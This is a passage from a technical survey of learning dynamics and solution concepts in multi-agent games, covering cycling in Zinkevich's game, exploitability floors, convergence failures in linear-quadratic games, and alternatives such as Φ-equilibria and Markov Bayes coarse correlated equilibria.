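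Forced exploration does not always help. If both players must play each action with probability at least 0.05, they stop at $(0.05, 0.05)$ instead, because the column player's speed depends only on the difference between $q$ and $p$. The column player could still gain 0.81 by playing L as often as allowed.

Noise in the transitions does remove these resting points. In the version that Bowling and Veloso use, with its small probability $\delta$ of landing in the opposite state, the speeds become

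$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (1-\delta)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = \delta(1-2p) + 2(1-2\delta)(q-p).$$

At $(0,0)$ the column player's speed is now $\delta$ instead of zero. Even when the column player always chooses R, it sometimes lands in the left state, where playing L would win against a row player who always plays D. Playing L slightly more often therefore immediately raises its payoff.

The centre is now the only resting point, and it still repels the players, so they circle forever. With $\delta = 0.01$, they settle into this loop:

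1. The row player always plays D, and the column player shifts from R to L, slowly at first and then faster.
2. Once $q$ passes one half, the row player starts to shift towards U. The column player reaches $q = 1$ when $p$ is about 0.17.
3. The row player carries on until it always plays U.
4. The same happens with the letters exchanged, and play returns to the start.

The loop takes about 7 units of time, or 710 updates at a step size of 0.01. With a smaller step size, the loop takes more updates but doesn't stop. The players visit the corners in the same order as the best responses do.

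### The lowest exploitability that training can reach

Researchers often judge self-play by plotting exploitability and expecting it to fall towards zero, but it cannot approach zero in a game with no restricted equilibrium. Exploitability varies continuously over a compact set of joint policies, so it has a minimum, which is positive because only an equilibrium has zero exploitability.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the lowest value is the duality gap. Exploitability adds what the row player could gain to what the column player could gain:

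$$\left[\max_{p'} u(p',q) - u(p,q)\right] + \left[u(p,q) - \min_{q'} u(p,q')\right] = \max_{p'} u(p',q) - \min_{q'} u(p,q').$$

The current payoff cancels, leaving a maximum that depends only on the column player's policy and a minimum that depends only on the row player's policy. The lowest possible value of the maximum is the min-max value, and the highest possible value of the minimum is the max-min value. The lowest exploitability is therefore the difference between the two values, and the players reach it when both use their best worst-case policies. In Zinkevich's game without noise, it is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4.

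The players reach this minimum at the centre, which gradient play moves away from. The table compares the centre with some points on or near the loop.

| $p$ (U) and $q$ (L) | Row player earns | Row player could gain | Column player could gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
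| 1/2 and 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

As the players cycle, exploitability swings between about 1/2 and 1. A practitioner who sees this would probably notice that something is wrong. But practitioners often evaluate the average of all past policies, which doesn't show the cycle here. The two halves of the loop mirror each other, so the averages of $p$ and $q$ both approach one half. The exploitability of the average policies falls during training, then flattens out near 1/4.

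A run stuck at the exploitability floor looks just like slow training, because progress usually slows as a run gets longer. Training for longer or lowering the learning rate, the natural responses to slow progress, cannot bring exploitability below the floor. The problem is easier to spot in deterministic rock-paper-scissors, where the gap is 2 and all nine joint policies have an exploitability of exactly 2.

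How exploitability is measured also changes the floor. Averaging over the players instead of adding would give 1/8 here. In large games, researchers estimate exploitability by training a new agent against the frozen policies. If that agent fails to find the best response, the estimate is too low and can fall below the floor. If it can play more policies than the agents it attacks, the floor rises. In Zinkevich's game, an attacker that can tell the three states apart raises exploitability to at least 1/2, whatever the restricted players do. With such an attacker, a floor above zero does not show that the game lacks a restricted equilibrium, because the attacker can exploit restricted agents at an equilibrium too.

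A better test is to train each side separately for its best worst case. Suppose the row player can guarantee itself a payoff of only 1/2, while the column player can only keep the row player's payoff down to 3/4. If more training doesn't narrow this gap, the likely cause is the set of available policies. The test is hard to do well with neural networks, since either optimisation may have got stuck. A useful check is to give the agents a richer set of policies and see whether the gap narrows.

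### Equilibria that learning moves away from

An equilibrium does not settle the matter, as linear-quadratic games show. These are a simplified model of several controllers acting on one physical system. The state $z_t$ is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and it changes according to

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + \sum_i B_i u_{i,t},$$

where $u_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s control and the matrices $A$ and $B_i$ are fixed. Each player pays a cost that is quadratic in the state and in its own control. The players use linear rules, $u_{i,t} = -K_i z_t$, and learn the numbers in $K_i$. This restriction costs them nothing, because the best response to linear rules is itself linear, and under standard assumptions the game has an equilibrium in such rules. With only one player, policy gradient finds the optimum.

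*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) proves that with several players, every point where all the gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium, as long as the starting states vary in every direction. So the players cannot get stuck at a point that isn't an equilibrium, as they do in the corners of Zinkevich's game. But the equilibrium can be a saddle point, where learning moves the players toward it along some directions and away from it along others. The paper also proves that players who start at random near such an equilibrium have zero probability of converging to it, however small their steps.

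In one example, each player learns two numbers. Near the equilibrium, the learning process has eigenvalues 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. Because the players are reducing their costs, deviations from the equilibrium shrink in directions with positive eigenvalues and grow in directions with negative ones. With a step size of 0.05, a deviation in the direction with eigenvalue −0.21 grows by about 1% per update and doubles roughly every 66 updates. The players started near the equilibrium and ended up on a cycle around it, and different starting points led to the same cycle.

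To see how common this is, Mazumdar and colleagues fixed the players' costs, drew 1,000 random matrices $A$, and counted the games whose equilibrium was a saddle point. They repeated this for many choices of cost. The share ranged from 0 to 25%, and it was at least 5% for all the costs they tried in games where the second player had no direct influence on the first state variable. But they also report finding no such games at one choice of costs when they varied this influence between −0.5 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the two statements are hard to reconcile. The exact shares therefore deserve some caution, though the examples don't depend on them.

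Averaging over time did not help either, though it does for fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors. In the two linear-quadratic games that Mazumdar and colleagues plotted, neither the players' average rules nor their average payoffs approached their equilibrium values. They argue that learners who estimate gradients from samples have the same problem, because on average they follow the same path.

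### What has changed since 2019

Later work shows that the result depends heavily on the game and the algorithm. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves convergence for three methods in which one player's updates run inside the other's. Mazumdar and colleagues note that an equilibrium of such a game cannot be a saddle point that repels the players.

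In *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium ...*, Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023) prove that the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient according to how much the state varies in each direction, converges in general-sum games with a fixed length, a unique equilibrium and enough random noise. The players' policies may change from step to step, and the noise can come from the environment or from the players' own exploration. They suggest that noise smooths the costs and helps the players escape from cycles. When they reran an experiment by Mazumdar and colleagues with a fixed length and added noise, the method converged for suitable starting policies and step sizes. In another example, it converged with less noise than the theorem requires.

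*A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2024) returns to games without noise or a fixed end. In the game with eigenvalues −0.21 and −0.06, the equilibrium repels ordinary gradient descent, but the natural policy gradient reached it from a nearby start with a well-chosen step size. The natural policy gradient failed from a more distant start.

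They then compared the natural policy gradient, the Gauss–Newton method and policy iteration on 1,000 random games, always starting from rules that do nothing. In the first two, each player responds to the others' current rules, though Gauss–Newton also takes the curvature of the costs into account. Policy iteration instead computes a one-step equilibrium for all the players at every update. This makes it an equilibrium learner, and it needs either a central computer or players who all know the whole game.

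| Method | Converged with two players | Converged with four players |
|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient | 5 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Gauss–Newton | 880 of 1,000 | 8 of 1,000 |
| Policy iteration | 960 of 1,000 | 945 of 1,000 |

Guan and colleagues used one fixed step size for each gradient method, so some of the failures may come from poor tuning. The drop from 880 to 8 for Gauss–Newton is still striking. Guan and colleagues suspect that the players overshoot together when each assumes the others will keep their strategies fixed.

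Another approach is to change the players' costs. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, penalise each player for departing from a guiding rule, with weight $\rho$. They prove that any guide that keeps the system stable will work, and that with a large enough weight, players who start close enough converge to an equilibrium of the altered game. The penalty biases the outcome, moving the players roughly a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the way from the original equilibrium to the guide, which is 0.1% at $\rho = 0.001$ and halfway at $\rho = 1$. In their numerical example, a weight of 0.001 was enough to stop the cycling. Their method also learned faster than earlier ones in simulations of a vehicle convoy and a six-player basketball formation. *Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games* (2024)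 also gets a positive result, by adding an entropy-based penalty.

Work from 2026 finds both convergence and oscillation. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) proves that independent policy gradient converges from any starting point in a class of continuous-time games where each player's rule has only a slope and an intercept. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026), the learning algorithm oscillates persistently in a game whose only equilibrium is unstable. In games with several stable equilibria, the same algorithm may converge to one of them or oscillate.

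Outside linear-quadratic games, the best guarantees are for potential games with many states. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) lists proofs that independent policy gradient methods converge in these games under both discounted and average reward.

### Whether any learning rule can always reach equilibrium

These failures concern particular algorithms, so a better rule might still reach an equilibrium in every game. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022; journal version *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, 2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that, in one sense, no rule can do so if it moves the players continuously and depends only on their current joint policy. The theorem holds however much the players know about one another's rewards, so it is much broader than Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem about uncoupled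 learning.

The proof uses a game with two players and three actions each. The game's equilibria form a closed loop with six sides in the four-dimensional space of joint policies. If a rule drew every starting point towards the loop as a whole, it would continuously shrink this space onto a ring. That is impossible because the space has no holes, so some starting points must fail to converge to the loop.

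One possible way around the theorem is to pick one equilibrium on the loop and head straight for it from everywhere. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that this rule does reach an equilibrium from every starting point, even in this game. The theorem excludes the rule only because it defines convergence more strictly, requiring that play cannot return to any point outside the equilibria, even with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Under this rule, such nudges could carry the players round the loop, away from the chosen equilibrium. The rule would then take them back across the middle, through joint policies that are not equilibria, and the cycle could repeat.

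The game is also unusual because its loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, and tiny changes break it into separate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues show that every game without such coincidences has a rule that converges in their strict sense. Their impossibility result for approximate equilibria is more robust, since it holds for a whole range of games around the original one. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no rule for these games converges in the same strict sense to the set of $\varepsilon$-equilibria, for values of $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09.

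Moving straight toward an equilibrium is not very useful as a learning rule, because the players would have to compute the equilibrium before taking a step. Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that the obstacle is computational, and that if some rule reached an equilibrium in every game and its next step were always quick to compute, every PPAD problem would have a fast algorithm. They prove this for rules that move straight toward one equilibrium, and they prove a similar consequence for a family of rules that divides the space among all the equilibria. They also show that if such a rule had an easily computed measure of progress, the classes PPAD and CLS would be the same, which most theorists doubt. The general conjecture is open, and they give evidence that the usual kind of proof, which treats the rule as a black box, cannot settle it.

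None of these theorems covers rules that use randomness or remember past play. According to Milionis and colleagues, Hart and Mas-Colell described a randomized rule in 2006 that reaches approximate equilibria. The theorems also concern the worst case. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are many more players than actions per player, a simple rule reaches a deterministic equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. This is somewhat encouraging for large populations of agents, though the result is about matrix games with random payoffs.

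### Learners that reached a restricted equilibrium

Bowling and Veloso tested WoLF-PHC, which learns faster when it is losing, in two matrix games that have an equilibrium whether or not one player is limited. Both players used the algorithm, with very small learning rates and many rounds.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, both players' policies converged to one third for each move. Bowling and Veloso then required one player to throw paper exactly half the time, the limit discussed earlier. That player kept Q-values for its two available mixes and adjusted the probability of choosing each. The opponent ran the unmodified algorithm without information about the limit.

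The policies converged again, this time to the restricted equilibrium, where the unrestricted player earns 1/6 a round. The best-response learner adapted to its opponent's weakness without being told about it, while an equilibrium learner that had solved the ordinary game would have earned 0 against the same opponent.

In Colonel Blotto, the policies converged both with and without the limit on the stronger player. Learning was so much faster with the limit that Bowling and Veloso plotted the two runs on time scales that differ by a factor of four. They attribute the speedup to the limited player having fewer numbers to learn, which is why designers impose such limits.

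These are early, small-scale results. Both games have a single state and both limits are convex, so Bowling and Veloso's theorem guarantees that each has a restricted equilibrium. They did not run the algorithm on Zinkevich's game, which has none.

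## Solution concepts that survive when Nash equilibrium fails

In Zinkevich's game no pair of playable policies is an equilibrium, so the players need a different target, and their training needs a different standard of success. The alternatives all weaken Nash equilibrium. Some give the agents more ways to randomise, and others require only that no agent can gain from certain changes of policy. Most always exist, but several are hard to compute, and not all apply to agents with restricted policies.

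### Mixtures of restricted policies

The most direct remedy is to let each agent draw a whole policy at random before play starts. In the version of Zinkevich's game without noise, suppose the column player tosses a coin once and then always plays L or always plays R. The row player earns $p$ against the first policy and $1-p$ against the second, so it averages 1/2 for any $p$. If the row player sets $p = 1/2$, the column player concedes 1/2 with either policy, and more if it mixes L and R within a round. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. With a single policy, the column player can guarantee only that it concedes at most 3/4.

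Restricted agents always have an equilibrium in mixtures. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that a game has one if every player's strategy set is compact and the payoffs vary continuously with the strategies. The best-response sets are convex for the same reason as in Nash's proof. But a player may have infinitely many strategies, which makes the set of mixtures infinite-dimensional, and Kakutani's theorem covers only finitely many dimensions. Glicksberg extended the theorem by applying it to finite-dimensional approximations of the set and taking a limit.

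Restricted policy spaces are compact by definition, and under discounting an agent's value varies continuously with the joint policy. The theorem does not require the policy spaces to be convex, so it covers neural networks with bounded weights as well as tables. The usual extra conditions for an equilibrium in single policies, given in *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022), are that each strategy set is convex and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in its own strategy. Quasi-concavity rules out a payoff with two separate peaks, such as the column player's payoff in Zinkevich's game, which peaks at always playing L and again at always playing R.

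*DUEL* (2026) applies Glicksberg's theorem to two neural networks, a challenger and a solver, that train against each other on reasoning about images. Its proof equates the max-min and min-max values over single settings of the networks' weights, but the theorem gives that equality only for distributions over weights. In Zinkevich's game, $p$ and $q$ meet the same conditions on the players, yet the max-min value is 1/2 and the min-max value is 3/4. *DUEL* also relies on weight decay and gradient clipping to keep the weights bounded. Gradient clipping limits only the size of each update, so a fixed limit on the weights would be a safer assumption.

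A mixture requires the column player to remember the result of its coin toss, so *Imperfect-Recall Games* excludes mixtures from its analysis. The toss also protects the column player only against opponents that cannot learn from earlier rounds. Other opponents could exploit it as they would a rock-paper-scissors player who repeats one random choice forever. The column player could toss the coin again at the start of each round, but it would have to know when a round starts, and it cannot tell the three states apart.

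According to *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024), an exact equilibrium in mixtures generally needs infinitely many policies, and finding one is NP-hard. By continuity, finitely many policies are enough for an approximate equilibrium, but a grid of policies with 10 values for each of 50 weights already contains $10^{50}$ policies.

PSRO avoids the grid by adding policies one at a time, but in the worst case it fails or has to add every strategy in the game. Zhang and colleagues show that this can happen even when an equilibrium mixes just three of 100 strategies, while a rule with access to the full payoffs would finish within five additions. Anytime PSRO and EPSRO use some of the full payoff information by choosing the mixture that is least exploitable by an opponent who can play any strategy in the game.

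A single network can represent a mixture if it receives random noise as an extra input, as in *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*. If the agent draws the noise once and keeps it for the whole game, each noise value selects a different policy. This saves storage, but Glicksberg's theorem may no longer guarantee an equilibrium. The theorem still applies when players are restricted to a closed convex set of mixtures, but the mixtures that one network can produce generally do not form such a set.

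### Policies with the best worst case

An agent that cannot randomise over policies can still choose the policy with the highest worst-case payoff. Such a max-min policy always exists for restricted agents, because the worst-case payoff varies continuously with the agent's policy and a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. This holds for policies represented as tables or as networks with bounded weights.

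Max-min policies need not form an equilibrium, as Bowling and Veloso point out, and they do not form one in Zinkevich's game. A max-min policy therefore guarantees one agent a minimum expected payoff but does not predict how play will go.

The guarantee can be unhelpful when the agents' interests are not opposed. In Bach or Stravinsky, the Bach-lover can guarantee itself an average of 2/3 by choosing the Bach concert with probability only 1/3, because it then earns 2/3 on average whichever concert the other player attends. If the Stravinsky-lover does the same, each player mostly goes to the concert it likes less, and each earns 2/3 on average. They would earn at least 1 each by agreeing on either concert.

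Finding a max-min policy is also difficult for a restricted agent, because it cannot solve for its policy one state at a time the way Minimax-Q does. Evaluating each candidate policy requires finding the opponent's best reply to it, which in practice means training an opponent almost to convergence before every small update of the agent.

### Equilibria that rule out only small changes

Gradient-based training tests small changes to a policy, so a natural weaker condition is that no small change helps. A joint policy is an $\varepsilon$-approximate $\delta$-local equilibrium if no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy by a distance of at most $\delta$. For neural networks, this distance is usually measured between weights.

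Whether a local equilibrium exists depends on how the tolerance $\varepsilon$ compares with the move length $\delta$. If a payoff's slope changes at a rate of at most $L$, a move of length $\delta$ can gain at most $\delta^2 L/2$ more than the slope predicts. At a first-order equilibrium, the slopes predict no gain for any agent from any allowed move, so no agent can gain more than $\delta^2 L/2$ by a move of length $\delta$. By the earlier argument from Brouwer's theorem, a first-order equilibrium always exists if the set of allowed weights is convex and compact. A local equilibrium therefore exists under the same conditions if $\varepsilon$ is at least $\delta^2 L/2$, but may not exist if $\varepsilon$ is smaller.

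Zinkevich's game has exactly three first-order equilibria. Two are the corners where learners get stuck, and the third is the centre, which they move away from.

| $p$ (U) and $q$ (L) | Row player earns | Column player's gain from moving $q$ by 0.1 | Column player's gain from its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.01 | 1/4 |

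Here $L$ is 2, so the largest gain from a move of 0.1 is exactly the $\delta^2 L/2$ that the definition allows. In the corners, the column player loses every round when it could win them all, yet the joint policy counts as a first-order equilibrium. The column player gains from a small move in all three cases, so the game has no local equilibrium in the strict sense.

First-order equilibria, where no player gains at first order from a small change, are hard to find. According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that the problem is PPAD-complete in two-player zero-sum games with constraints that link the players' choices. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that it remains PPAD-hard when each player has separate constraints, even if these only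 keep every variable between 0 and 1. Two competing networks with clipped weights have constraints of this kind. The equivalent problem for a single player is much easier, so the difficulty comes from having two players with opposed goals.

Finding an approximate first-order equilibrium can be hard even when payoffs are simple. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard even if the payoff is a quadratic polynomial with no squared variables and each variable appears in at most three terms. The 2026 paper on team games by Anagnostides and colleagues also proves PPAD-completeness for quadratic payoffs. Both results hold when the allowed error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the problem. They concern the worst case, so gradient methods may still find first-order equilibria in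 many particular games.

### Equilibria that rule out a chosen set of changes

Another approach is to list the changes that an agent should not want to make. A strategy modification $\phi$ is a rule that turns any policy into another, such as "switch to always L" or "swap the probabilities of L and R". Let $\Phi_i$ be a set of modifications for agent $i$. A distribution $\sigma$ over joint policies $x$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Φ-equilibrium if, for every agent,

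$$\max_{\phi \in \Phi_i} E_{x \sim \sigma}\left[u_i(\phi(x_i), x_{-i})\right] \le E_{x \sim \sigma}\left[u_i(x)\right] + \varepsilon,$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff. Amy Greenwald and Amir Jafari introduced the concept in 2003. If $\Phi_i$ contains every rule that ignores the current policy and always returns the same one, the result is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If it contains every possible rule, the result is a correlated equilibrium.

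When Glicksberg's theorem applies, the game has an equilibrium in mixtures over policies. At that equilibrium, no agent can gain by any change of policy, including the changes in the set Φ, so it is also a Φ-equilibrium. A Φ-equilibrium can be much easier to compute than an equilibrium in mixtures, because the agents' policies may be correlated and Φ may be small.

**Finite sets.** Cai and colleagues give an efficient learning algorithm for any finite set of modifications. Each agent repeats the following steps for $T$ rounds:

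1. Keep a weight for each modification, higher for those that would have earned more in the past. The standard Hedge algorithm sets the weights.
2. Start from any fixed policy and apply a modification drawn according to the weights. Apply another to the result, and continue until there is a chain of $\sqrt{T}$ policies.
3. Play one policy from the chain, chosen uniformly at random.
4. Work out what each modification of that policy would have earned, and update the weights.

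Applying one more random modification to a random policy in the chain moves the choice one place along, so the new distribution differs from the old one only at the two ends. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this changes the average payoff by at most $1/\sqrt{T}$. Hedge ensures that no single modification does much better than the weighted average of all of them.

With probability at least $1-\beta$, the agent's total regret is at most $8\sqrt{T(\log|\Phi_i| + \log(1/\beta))}$. For example, $\Phi_i$ could contain 1,000 modifications, each of which switches to a different policy saved during training. After a million rounds, with probability at least 99%, the agent could have gained at most about 0.027 per round by applying any one of these modifications throughout.

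This result covers restricted policies because the theorem requires only that payoffs are bounded and that each agent's strategy set is convex and compact. Weights that each lie in a fixed range form such a set, even though the policies they represent may not. However, the guarantee covers only the modifications on the list, and the agent has to evaluate all of them in every round.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain from any of infinitely many changes to its policy, and computing one is NP-hard when payoffs are not concave. Cai and colleagues therefore use infinite sets that contain only changes of length at most $\delta$. In one set, the agent adds the same small shift to its policy every time, then moves to the nearest allowed policy if the shift takes it outside the allowed region. In another, it moves a small fraction of the way towards one fixed policy. A third consists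 of all weighted averages of a finite number of small changes.

For the first two sets, ordinary gradient descent finds an approximate Φ-equilibrium. After a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon + \delta^2 L/2$ on average by deviating within the set. The proof replaces each payoff with its linear approximation, which adds an error of at most $\delta^2L/2$, and then uses the regret bound for linear payoffs. A modified version of the algorithm for finite sets handles the third set.

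Gradient descent is thus guaranteed to find Φ-equilibria quickly, although finding a first-order equilibrium in a single joint policy is PPAD-hard. The difference arises because a Φ-equilibrium is a distribution over everything the agents played, so they may keep changing their policies. But a run stuck in a corner of Zinkevich's game also satisfies the condition, because the column player gains exactly the tolerated $\delta^2$ from a small shift. The corner is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, since switching to the other letter would gain 1.

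Reducing the error much below $\delta^2$ is NP-hard if the set contains all small changes, even for a single agent. If the set contains shifts that stop at the boundary, instead of shifts that move to the nearest allowed policy, gradient descent can have regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds.

Several later papers look for larger sets of equilibria that are still tractable. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) gives an algorithm for a related kind of local Φ-equilibrium. The algorithm also does not require concave payoffs, and its running time grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (2025) shows that online gradient descent minimises a form of regret that lies between ordinary regret and swap regret. In matrix games, gradient learners satisfy more constraints than a coarse correlated equilibrium requires,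 but they do not always reach a correlated equilibrium. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) studies these additional constraints.

In concave games, efficient algorithms can find linear correlated equilibria, in which no player gains from any linear modification of its strategy. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) lists as an open question whether this extends to every set of modifications described by a moderate number of parameters. Neural network policies generally do not give concave payoffs, so the algorithms for finite sets of modifications and for small changes are more relevant to them.

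### Treating each decision as a separate player

An agent that forgets could treat each of its decisions as if a different player made it. *Imperfect-Recall Games* calls the result a multiselves equilibrium. At each decision point, the agent checks whether another choice there would be better, assuming it behaves as planned everywhere else.

If an agent can face the same decision twice without knowing it, the question of whether it would gain by changing its choice has two readings. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the new choice applies every time the agent is in this situation, while under causal decision theory (CDT) it applies only this once. Suppose a driver who can't remember passing earlier exits earns 6 for taking the third exit and 0 otherwise. Always exiting is a CDT equilibrium, because a driver who passes the first exit just once will take the second, which also pays 0.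 It is not an EDT equilibrium, because a driver who tosses a coin at every exit earns $6 \times 1/8 = 0.75$ on average. The best rule, passing each exit with probability 2/3, earns about 0.89.

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. CDT equilibria always exist, because they are exactly the first-order equilibria of the game. An EDT equilibrium may not exist when there are several players, and deciding approximately whether one exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. EDT and CDT equilibria coincide if no player can face the same decision twice without knowing it, so in that case both always exist.

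In Zinkevich's game, each player has only one decision point, because all three states look the same to it. The EDT equilibria are therefore the same as the Nash equilibria, and neither kind exists. The CDT equilibria are the two corners and the centre. When the column player always plays R and the row player always plays D, the column player gains nothing by replacing one R with an L. It would win by replacing both, but a CDT equilibrium only has to rule out gains from a single replacement.

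CDT equilibria can be arbitrarily bad, even for an agent acting alone. Its decisions can get stuck, like the two robots that keep sweeping the floor when lifting the table together would earn far more. Finding a CDT equilibrium is PPAD-complete with several players, though with one player it can be done quickly to moderate precision. The theory covers agents that forget or cannot tell situations apart, as long as they can choose any action probabilities at each decision point. A neural network with too few weights may not be able to do this.

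### Stationary coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute

In matrix games, coarse correlated equilibria are easy to find, for example by no-regret learning. The natural counterpart in a stochastic game is a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium. Each time play reaches a state, a mediator draws a joint action from a fixed distribution for that state, and no agent gains by ignoring the mediator and following its own policy. Such an equilibrium always exists under discounting, because Fink's stationary Nash equilibrium is one.

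Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2023), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even approximately, when two players take turns and the discount factor is 1/2. The mediator doesn't help in these games because only one player acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to coordinate. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium therefore amounts to a stationary Nash equilibrium. In the keep-or-send game, for instance, the players can do no better than the random equilibrium described earlier.

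The proof encodes a circuit as a stochastic game. Each state has two actions, and the probability of choosing the second represents a value in the circuit. The rewards and transitions in small groups of states force these probabilities to follow the circuit's rules at any approximate equilibrium. Finding such an equilibrium therefore gives consistent values for the whole circuit, and finding those values is known to be PPAD-hard. Most of the extra work is in making the construction hold with only two players, since a player who controls many states might sacrifice reward in one part of the circuit for reward in another.

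This version of the theorem requires the policy to be an approximate equilibrium from every starting state. If this is required only from a given starting distribution, the known hardness result holds only if the allowed error is inversely proportional to the number of states, or if an unproved conjecture is true. The proofs are for tabular games, but they also apply to networks large enough to represent every policy.

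Policies that depend on the time step avoid the problem, and value iteration finds such an equilibrium if the game is known, as it did in the keep-or-send game. If the game is unknown, the SPoCMAR algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues learns one with a number of samples that grows polynomially with the number of states, actions and players. Earlier methods either needed a number of samples that grew exponentially with the number of players or produced policies that depend on the history of play. However, the bound for SPoCMAR contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^{10}$, which is ten billion at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how the problem scales than for practical training.

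### What actor-critic and policy-gradient learners produce on average

Agents that learn as they play don't follow a schedule fixed in advance, so an equilibrium with time-dependent policies does not describe them well. Their regret against a whole alternative policy is hard to measure, because under that policy play would have reached different states and the other agents would have learned different things. The record of actual play does not show what those agents would then have done.

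D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by asking about one action at a time. Their Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint policies and states with the following properties:

1. Chance draws a joint stationary policy $\Pi$, then a state $s$ according to how often $\Pi$ visits each state.
2. The agents see the state but not the policy. Each can either take the action that $\Pi$ would choose or commit to a fixed action of its own, for this step only.
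3. From the next step on, everyone follows $\Pi$.
4. In every state that occurs, no agent gains on average by committing to a fixed action.

Let $\mu(\cdot\mid s)$ be the distribution of policies given the state, and $Q_i^\Pi(s,a)$ the value to agent $i$ of the joint action $a$ if everyone follows $\Pi$ afterwards. The last condition is that for every fixed action $b_i$,

$$E_{\Pi \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s),\, a \sim \Pi}\left[Q_i^{\Pi}(s,a)\right] \ge E_{\Pi \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s),\, a \sim \Pi}\left[Q_i^{\Pi}(s,(b_i,a_{-i}))\right].$$

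In a game with one state, this is an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium. If the distribution contains only one joint policy and that policy visits every state, the policy is a stationary Nash equilibrium.

D'Andrea and Light illustrate the idea with two players who can invest in a shared resource that is either good or bad. Each player earns 1 per step while the resource is good. Investing costs 1/2, and in the bad state each investment raises the chance of reaching the good state by 1/3. Each player wants to invest in the bad state only if the other does so with probability below 1/2. In the three stationary equilibria, only player 1 invests, only player 2 invests, or each invests with probability 1/2. A mediator with a stationary rule adds no equilibria to these three.

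Suppose learning moves back and forth between two joint policies. In the first, player 1 invests with probability 2/3 and player 2 never invests. In the second, the roles are reversed. Neither is an equilibrium. By committing to invest, player 1 would gain about 0.04 under the first policy and lose about 0.04 under the second. If a visit to the bad state is equally likely to occur under either policy, the gains and losses cancel. Player 1 would lose on average by committing never to invest, so the pair of policies is a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium.

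Learning reaches this set if the agents have low regret in each state separately and accurately estimate the value of the joint policy they are currently using. D'Andrea and Light prove that two standard kinds of algorithm meet both conditions in any finite discounted game, even if the policies never converge.

The first is an actor-critic method. Its critic keeps a table of value estimates, and its actor runs a no-regret algorithm in each state, using those estimates as rewards. The critic learns faster than the actor, so its estimates can keep up as the policies change. Each agent needs to see the others' actions but not their policies or rewards. Agents explore randomly, but less over time. The theorem also assumes that random play can reach any state from any other.

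The second is a policy gradient method that keeps the policies fixed during each episode and then updates them from the total reward. It doesn't require the agents to see one another's actions.

The guaranteed speeds differ greatly. For policy gradient, the bound shrinks like the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes. For the actor-critic method with two players and two states, it shrinks slightly more slowly than $T^{-1/12}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so halving it takes over 4,000 times as many steps. With more players, it shrinks even more slowly. These are upper bounds on the error, so actual learning may be faster.

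D'Andrea and Light also prove a converse, that for every Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium, some learning algorithms with low regret and accurate estimates produce exactly that distribution. So a sharper prediction would need further assumptions about the learners.

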